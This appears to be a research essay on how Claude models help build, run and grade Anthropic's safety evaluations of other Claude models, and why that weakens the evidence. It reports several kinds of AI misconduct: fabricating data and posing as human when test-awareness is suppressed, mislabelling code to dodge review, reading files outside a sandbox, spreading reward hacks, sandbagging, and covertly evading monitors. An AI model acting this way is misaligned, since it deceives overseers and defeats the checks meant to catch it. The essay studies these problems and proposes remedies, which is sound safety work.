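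Some of the evidence behind the release didn't depend on that code. Anthropic used benchmark cutoffs to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do that job with current or near-future tools. A bug in a test script would not have changed their daily experience of the model. However, METR considered a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence.

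Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, in part because it had limited reliability on complex tasks. That argument weakens as models become more capable.

The disclosure drew criticism. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, called Anthropic more transparent than any other leading lab but criticized it for acknowledging the circularity without resolving it.

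### Mythos Preview reviews the Opus 4.7 assessment

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to check a near-final draft of the alignment section of the system card. Mythos Preview had access to relevant internal discussions on Slack. It is a more capable model than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had decided on 7 April not to release it generally.

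*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), an essay on the card, quotes Anthropic's instruction to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted "a broadly accurate summary of the state of our internal investigations" and asked the model to compare the draft with the discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important shortcomings.

Mythos Preview judged the draft a fair summary. It found that the draft disclosed the three concerns staff had discussed most:

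- Opus 4.7 showed more signs of recognising tests.
- It had become worse at resisting some kinds of misuse.
- When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased by more than that of recent earlier models.

In the suppression experiment, Opus 4.7 sometimes fabricated data, claimed to be human, or inserted fake vulnerabilities into code after failing to find real ones. Anthropic described the overall effect as modest but the results as "moderately concerning", because some of the model's honesty might depend on its situation looking like a test. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". A summary that emphasized either the fabrications or the favorable conclusion could easily mislead readers.

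Mythos Preview did criticise the assessment's emphasis, writing that some points in the opening summary were "milder" than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used during the work. It also cautioned that staff had worked under "real time pressure" and wanted more time to resolve open questions, particularly about the model's awareness of tests. Anthropic also had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), a post on a site for software developers, quotes Anthropic's one-sentence reply: "We broadly agree with Claude Mythos Preview's summary of limitations to the assessment."

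In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked whether the draft matched its internal investigations, not whether those investigations were correct. If everyone at the company had overlooked the same problem, the draft could have passed. He also doubts that the instruction gave the model full permission to say what it thought.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended having Mythos Preview review the draft summary. Outsiders can't read the company's Slack, and he thinks they can more easily trust Anthropic to report a model's answer honestly than trust Anthropic's own judgment on a messy question where it would prefer one answer. This is a good argument if the model would object to a bad draft. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know what would happen if someone made the summary unreasonable to varying degrees. Anthropic could, for example, delete the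 finding about deception and run the review again. If Mythos Preview still called the draft fair, its approval of the real one would be very weak evidence of fairness.

### Three more reviews

Anthropic published similar reviews in its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

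| Models assessed | Reviewer | Main criticisms or limitations | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | No test looked specifically for training-gaming; the draft could have connected its evidence about the model stopping work early | Broadly reasonable; better measurements of training-gaming would be ideal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | The draft omitted some problems fixed in development, some commercially sensitive details, and the reasons for decisions that made some results worse | Broadly reasonable, but perhaps slightly too warm |
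| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | The draft didn't cover how the model behaves when directing other agents, and understated how often it made confident claims and then retracted them | Broadly reasonable; plans to study settings with several agents and develop new measures of overconfidence |

The criticism about training-gaming is the most useful of these. Training-gaming means behaving in whatever way will score well in training rather than doing what the task is meant to achieve. In about one training episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would accept, even where that differed from what the task required. Anthropic concluded that this had not led to more unwanted behaviour. Mythos Preview wrote in response that no evaluation had tested specifically for training-gaming, so readers learned that the evidence for this reassuring conclusion was incomplete.

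The later cards also describe the method in more detail. Mythos Preview could search many of Anthropic's Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion of each assessment, and could delegate parts of the job to other AI agents. Its instructions said that Anthropic didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to methods of misuse or publish claims it couldn't substantiate. They also said that the company otherwise preferred transparency and didn't want to publish anything false or misleading in important ways.

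Those limits also applied to the review, which Mythos Preview wrote for publication. In the June card, Anthropic said the review's tone seemed warmer than the model's accompanying list of candidate concerns merited. Anthropic published the review but not the list. Readers would probably have learned more from even a redacted list, because they could have seen what the reviewer noticed but left out.

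The reviews are also less independent of one another than they appear. While preparing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview would come across its own review of Opus 4.7 in the internal records and produce a very similar one. Staff added a note asking it to avoid discussion of earlier reviews and warning it where "spoilers" might appear. The note was sensible, and it helps that Anthropic disclosed the problem, but blocking access to the old reviews would have been more reliable than asking the model not to read them.

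Two oddities in the published reviews make it harder to tell who is speaking. In June, Mythos Preview wrote about "my alignment properties", although it was reviewing Mythos 5. Anthropic left the mistake in and corrected it in the caption. In July, Mythos 5 wrote its review in Anthropic's voice, beginning with how "we asked a Claude model" to read the draft. The review ends, "We made revisions in response to this review." Readers can't tell whether the model wrote that sentence before any revisions were made or Anthropic's staff added it afterwards.

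The card doesn't list the revisions either. Its section on informal reports mentions overconfident claims and "theatrical retractions" but gives no figures, even though the reviewer had complained that the draft understated the company's internal measurements. A short list of changes would have shown how much the review achieved.

### The larger share of the work

Claude models read most of the evidence in these assessments, and reviewing drafts is a small part of their work. For Opus 5, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly.

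AI models had an even larger role in Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5. An investigator model conducted about 2,900 sessions, in which it invented users and tools and tried to provoke bad behaviour. It worked from about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most written by people. A separate judge model scored the replies on several dozen measures, including deception and harmful sexual content.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts, too many for people to read themselves. The assessment drew on over a hundred hours of expert time, but a hundred hours spread over 100,000 transcripts would leave less than four seconds for each. Experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand and relied on automated screening for the rest.

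Anthropic doesn't always name the model it used as a judge. In a public summary of its honesty tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that "another AI model" reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. A reader would want to know whether the judge was closely related to the model it was judging, and the same question applies to the unnamed grader in the ICLR statement for Model T.

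Claude also helped Anthropic look for serious incidents it might have missed. Anthropic already knew of four cases during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

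Finding all four is encouraging, but the sample is so small that a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. Anthropic could have tested the search more thoroughly by planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude found. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

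### Rules about declaring the help

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to publish an analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. The company's description of this requirement in the Opus 4.8 card includes analysing how the model's abilities and tendencies change earlier conclusions about risk, but doesn't mention reporting which models wrote, ran or graded the tests. Anthropic calls the Claude reviews "an experimental source of additional assurance", a description that doesn't commit it to continuing to publish them.

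Among the shortcomings of Mythos 5 compared with human researchers, Anthropic's June card lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. This suggests that Anthropic treats some AI-written code differently internally. Extra review does more for safety than a disclosure statement, because someone has to look at the code, but the model can avoid that review if it chooses how its code is labeled. A record of authorship that the coding system makes automatically would be safer than one that depends on the model's account.

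The same card gives examples of how staff used Mythos 5, including translating prompts for safety evaluations and strengthening an evaluation pipeline from a single prompt. Navaie's provenance log could record both kinds of help for each test. Anthropic already publishes examples, so the next step would be a table showing, for each major result, which model wrote the test, which model graded it and what a person checked.

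### Credit for AI-made mathematics

In mathematics, AI companies have made their models' contributions much more prominent. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The byline conflicts with the usual rule that an AI cannot be an author, but the account of who found and checked the argument is clearer than most disclosure statements.

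OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, posted that October, also came from an unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is correct, but readers of a safety experiment would need the number of attempts to interpret the successes, as in the example of the 40 analyses.

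Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI had to correct the record, and Anthropic would have to do the same for a paper signed by Claude.

### Outsiders who see more than the public

Outsiders can check a company's safety claims by running their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Mythos 5. The institute tried prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue. Like Anthropic, it found that Mythos 5 continued text describing its own supposed misbehaviour more readily than other recent Claude models did.

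Some questions require access to a company's internal evidence. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material, so it could judge what the public was missing. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether the redactions were appropriate, then edited the report in response to both reviews.

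METR's October 2026 review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, shows how much that access can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

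The Claude reviewers had also seen internal material, and had found Anthropic's drafts broadly fair. METR reached a harsher verdict, but it reviewed a different document and addressed a harder question. The Claude models checked whether a draft matched what staff believed, while METR assessed whether the evidence justified the conclusion. The verdicts don't contradict each other, because a report can accurately describe what staff believe even if the evidence for those beliefs is weak.

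METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have learned this only from METR.

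## Can safety evidence be trusted when the tested model helped produce it?

When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own tests, critics called the assessment circular. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tested model helped to build a test or interpret its results.
2. The model's errors or aims could have shifted the result.
3. The remaining checks would probably have missed the shift.
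4. The result therefore supports the model's safety less than it would have if the model had played no part.

A faulty grader written by the tested model doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A safe model could write one and pass the test, and the verdict would be correct even though readers had little reason to believe it.

### What a pass is worth

A made-up example shows how much the model's help could matter. Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.10, so a pass is 9.5 times as likely from a safe model. A reader who initially sees a 10% chance that the model is unsafe should lower that to about 1.2% after a pass.

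Suppose the model helped write the grader and, if unsafe, had a 20% chance of compromising the test so that it was sure to pass. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.28 (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), and the ratio falls from 9.5 to about 3.4. The pass is still evidence of safety, but the chance that a passing model is unsafe rises to about 3.2%, nearly three times what the reader would otherwise have thought.

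A test compromised by accident is hardly better evidence than one compromised on purpose. If a bug had a 20% chance of making the grader pass every model, safe or not, the remaining risk would be about 3.1%.

A stricter test wouldn't help much either, unless the company also checked the model's part in it. Cutting an unsafe model's normal chance of passing from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio for a sound test from 9.5 to 95. With the 20% chance of compromise, the ratio would rise only from 3.4 to 4.6, and no further cut could take it above 4.75.

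The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for any system card. Much of the disagreement over circularity is about how high that figure should be.

### Anthropic's replies

A company that has disclosed its model's help can hardly dispute the first premise, but it can sometimes reply that a different model did the work. For the September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the earlier Mythos 5 as the judge in its behavioural audit. This reply depends on records of which model ran rather than on the tests in doubt. It is only a partial answer, because two models from one company probably share much of their training data and some mistakes.

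One problem is that a model with harmful aims might deliberately make its own tests more lenient. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 hadn't done this, citing its training methods, the lack of any sign of such aims, and the model's unreliability.

The lack of any sign depends partly on the tests in doubt. Anthropic's confidence in its training methods is less directly circular, but presumably comes from assessing earlier models in much the same way. The model's unreliability is the best reason, because staff could see it fail at ordinary work without running a test. But that reason may not apply to newer models. In some evaluations, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 better than every other model it tested at carrying out a covert side task without a monitor noticing.

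The other problem is that a model can break a test by accident. This is more likely when the model is too error-prone to sabotage one.

Anthropic responds to the premise about remaining checks that it has many, but Claude models carry out a large part of most of them. In the assessment of Mythos 5.1, the audit sessions were run by Mythos 5 and a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. Opus 4.8 screened training records for cheating, a Claude-based investigator examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, and Mythos 5 reviewed the draft report. People read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that Anthropic generated for the assessment.

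Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which a partner was testing it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Another miss involved computer-use environments, the simulated desktops in which Anthropic trains its models. About half of them rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic had checked them with older models, which missed some of the tricks that a newer model found. Staff eventually caught the problem by reading training records. An AI checker could likewise approve a safety test that a more capable model can exploit.

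More checking of the same kind won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three recent models. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring this, but as cheema points out, it offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the audit.

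### Errors that nobody intends

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute imagine a company whose AI agents research whether its next model is safe, then combine the findings into an overall estimate of the risk. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

Their argument starts from the fact that alignment researchers can't directly measure what they care about, because they can't put a model in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does. Instead, they rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models they have deliberately made misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about a more capable model in real use. Researchers trying to improve a model's coding have an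 easier job, because they can run it on coding problems and count the correct answers.

Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments hard to supervise, meaning that they lack clear criteria and people tend to make systematic errors in them. Work that seems routine can require many of these judgments. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario and what an ambiguous reply means. In the earlier example, where a model suggests ten kinds of sabotage and the researcher tests only those, the study depends on a judgment of this kind.

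The next step is that reviewers may find AI errors harder to spot than human ones, for several reasons:

- **Training on approval.** Developers train models to produce work that people rate highly. This removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.
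- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can, which leaves reviewers less time for each result.
- **Difficulty.** Future safety arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare how many errors reviewers miss in AI research and in human research. Unfamiliar mistakes might be easier to spot because they look odd, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

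Some of the cited figures are worrying. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. These rates should be lower for ordinary research tasks, which are usually possible. But a safety researcher may well ask an agent for something impossible, such as a test that proves a model will never deceive anyone.

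Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they could all fail if they assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong. Counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would then be a mistake, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

Suppose the model in the earlier example passes two tests. If the tests are sound and independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to about 0.12%. If they share a grader, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of having compromised both tests, the chance falls only to about 2.5%. A reader who wrongly treated the tests as sound and independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

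Human researchers' work is correlated too, because they share theories, methods and habits. But two researchers who make the same mistake at least make it separately. A company can run a thousand copies of one model, and those copies share everything they learned in training, including any errors.

### Whether Claude goes easy on Claude

Claude models might be lenient when they grade other Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for this. A small Claude model produced transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. Larger models then scored how safe the behaviour was. Anthropic told the grader either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another leading model had, and compared the scores.

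Some earlier models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were measurably more lenient when they thought Claude was responsible. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Five months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of about 0.1 points.

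A bias of 0.1 points is too small to get an obvious lie scored as an honest answer. The test also needs no further AI judge to interpret the result, because it is the difference between two scores for the same transcript.

Comparing a grader's scores for the same answer under different author labels measures only the effect of the label. Suppose a Claude grader doesn't count half-truths as lies. It will mark a half-truth as honest whether it is told that Claude or another model wrote it. The scores are the same, so the grader appears unbiased even though it has missed every half-truth.

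In another part of the Mythos Preview assessment, Opus 4.6 scored how well the model followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic warned that a model might score well simply because it reasons like its grader. But it doubted that the grader's biases explained much of the result, citing an earlier self-preference test. Although that test can rule out strong favouritism, the model may still have scored well because it reasons like Opus 4.6.

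One criticism of the Opus 4.8 assessment is that its evaluators came largely from one model family. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored the constitution test, and a variant of it and Mythos Preview were investigators in the behavioural audit. Such closely related models may agree that Opus 4.8 behaved well because it did, or only because they share a standard for good behaviour.

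Anthropic could measure how often AI graders make the same mistakes by having people label a few thousand transcripts, then giving the same transcripts to Claude graders and to graders built on other companies' models. If two Claude models missed mostly the same lies, a second Claude grader would add very little.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Errors can also become correlated during the work, when agents see what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

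Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An automatic check gave that label to any code that passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not reliably prevent later ones. A reviewer running on the same model as the other agents rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though the record nearly always labelled that cheat as rejected.

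The reviewer's success counts against a simple version of the circularity argument, because it shows that a model can be quite good at finding faults in work by another copy of itself. But these cheats broke a written rule, and the reviewer's job was to decide whether to accept the code. Faults in a shared blind spot would be harder to catch, because neither copy would recognize them as faults.

In networks of 256 agents, where no label marked any code as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. Warnings helped much less in smaller teams once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

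AI agents that build a safety test together could easily copy one another's shortcuts. For example, eight agents might build a deception test in a shared code repository. One can't get a check to pass, so it writes code that just returns the expected answer. The others see that the system accepted this code and do the same in their own parts. The team could truthfully report that eight agents built the test and reviewed one another's work, but a reader would be wrong to count them as eight independent reviewers.

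The results may not carry over to every team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

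AI models also helped score these experiments. A program flagged suspicious code, and the models classified it as cheating or not without being shown which condition it came from. They also checked a random 10% of the unflagged code for any cheats the program had missed.

### People make mistakes too

One could reply that people write faulty graders too, and nobody calls a test circular because a person wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains errors, and that whole fields can share them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers can't rely on the same process, because they might discover their mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. But this problem affects safety research done by people as well as by AI.

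A researcher's mistakes are usually unrelated to the faults of the model being tested. A tired researcher might misplace a bracket and spoil the grading, but that is no more likely when the model tells half-truths. If the tested model writes the grader, however, the same misunderstanding of honesty can lead it to tell half-truths and to write code that accepts them, so the test is most likely to miss the faults the model has.

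However, AI help makes much larger tests possible. If people read 300 transcripts and find no deception, the true rate could still be about 1%. An AI judge that reads 30,000 and finds none could lower that limit to about 0.01%, provided it recognises deception. If it always misses half-truths, the 30,000 transcripts provide no evidence about them. AI judges are therefore worth using, but a very large sample doesn't replace a second opinion on their verdicts.

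### Ways to recover independence

The table extends the example from the start of this section to compare some remedies. Each row shows the chance that the model is unsafe after it passes, given a 10% chance before the test.

| Evidence | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| One sound test | 1.2% |
| One test that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of having compromised | 3.2% |
| The same test, after a check that would expose three-quarters of such compromises finds nothing | 1.5% |
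| Two tests that share the 20% chance of compromise | 2.5% |
| One test with the 20% chance, and one sound test by outsiders | 0.3% |

A good check of the first test is much more useful than a second test with the same weakness. A separate test of equal quality is more useful than either, even though it leaves the first test in doubt.

**Graders from other companies.** If two graders each miss 20% of lies and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of lies. If they miss exactly the same lies, that figure stays at 20%. The mistakes of a grader from another company should be closer to independent, and the large differences between models in Vaid's experiments suggest that models don't all fail in the same way. But AI companies train on much of the same public text and all train their models to please human raters, so some shared mistakes are likely. Companies may also be reluctant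 to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Outside researchers could use two graders with fairly little extra work by having both score every answer and reading only the answers on which they disagree.

**Human checks of samples** help only if people look at the right samples. For the Mythos Preview card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, partly for signs of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A researcher then reviewed the 20 that scored above a low threshold. Anthropic reports that one showed genuine sandbagging-related behaviour.

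That review measured how often the grader raised a false alarm, but not how often it missed something, because the researcher read only the transcripts the grader had flagged. Reading a random 100 of the other 980 transcripts would have helped, although even if the researcher had found no misses in that sample, there could still have been up to about 27 among the 980 (at 95% confidence).

Researchers can also hide known errors in the work to measure how much reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this for a collection of research papers. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in the papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses, though only for errors the first team thought of.

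Outside replication is the best remedy when outsiders write their own test. If they reuse the company's harness, they also reproduce its bugs, and using the same Claude model as a grader reproduces that model's standard for honesty. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, so readers have far fewer independent results than they might expect from the length of the system card.

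Outside evaluators can miss problems too. After finding that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the partner searched its earlier results. They showed that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation, and nobody seems to have noticed at the time.

Reviewing a system card is also different from repeating its tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models. Such a review can show readers which claims they cannot check, but it adds no new evidence about how the models behave. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further because METR saw internal evidence, but METR was still judging the company's evidence rather than collecting new evidence.

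Companies could also rely on fewer pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a small set of results has a simpler pattern of shared assumptions, which people are more likely to work out. But if an AI agent selects the most important papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment. A company could reduce this problem by having people choose the few results that the release decision depends on, and paying for outside tests of those.

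### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure affects how much readers trust a result, but it doesn't improve the test. In the example, a reader who doesn't know that the model helped write the grader will estimate the remaining risk at 1.2%, while one who knows will estimate it at 3.2%. The informed reader's estimate is more accurate, but both rely on the same doubtful test. Only a further check or an independent result can bring the risk back down.

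Readers need detailed disclosures to know which results to discount. Anthropic didn't specify which of Opus 4.6's tests the model had debugged, so a cautious reader has to discount all of them, including some it may not have worked on. If a provenance log named the model behind each test and grader, readers could discount only the affected results. They could also see which results share a grader and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

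However, researchers can disclose only what they know. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose files contained the solution, and the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A safety researcher whose assistant took a similar shortcut while writing a grader could sign an honest disclosure statement that omitted the shortcut, the most important fact. Testing the grader on a few dozen answers that people had already marked, including half-truths, would be more likely to expose the problem.
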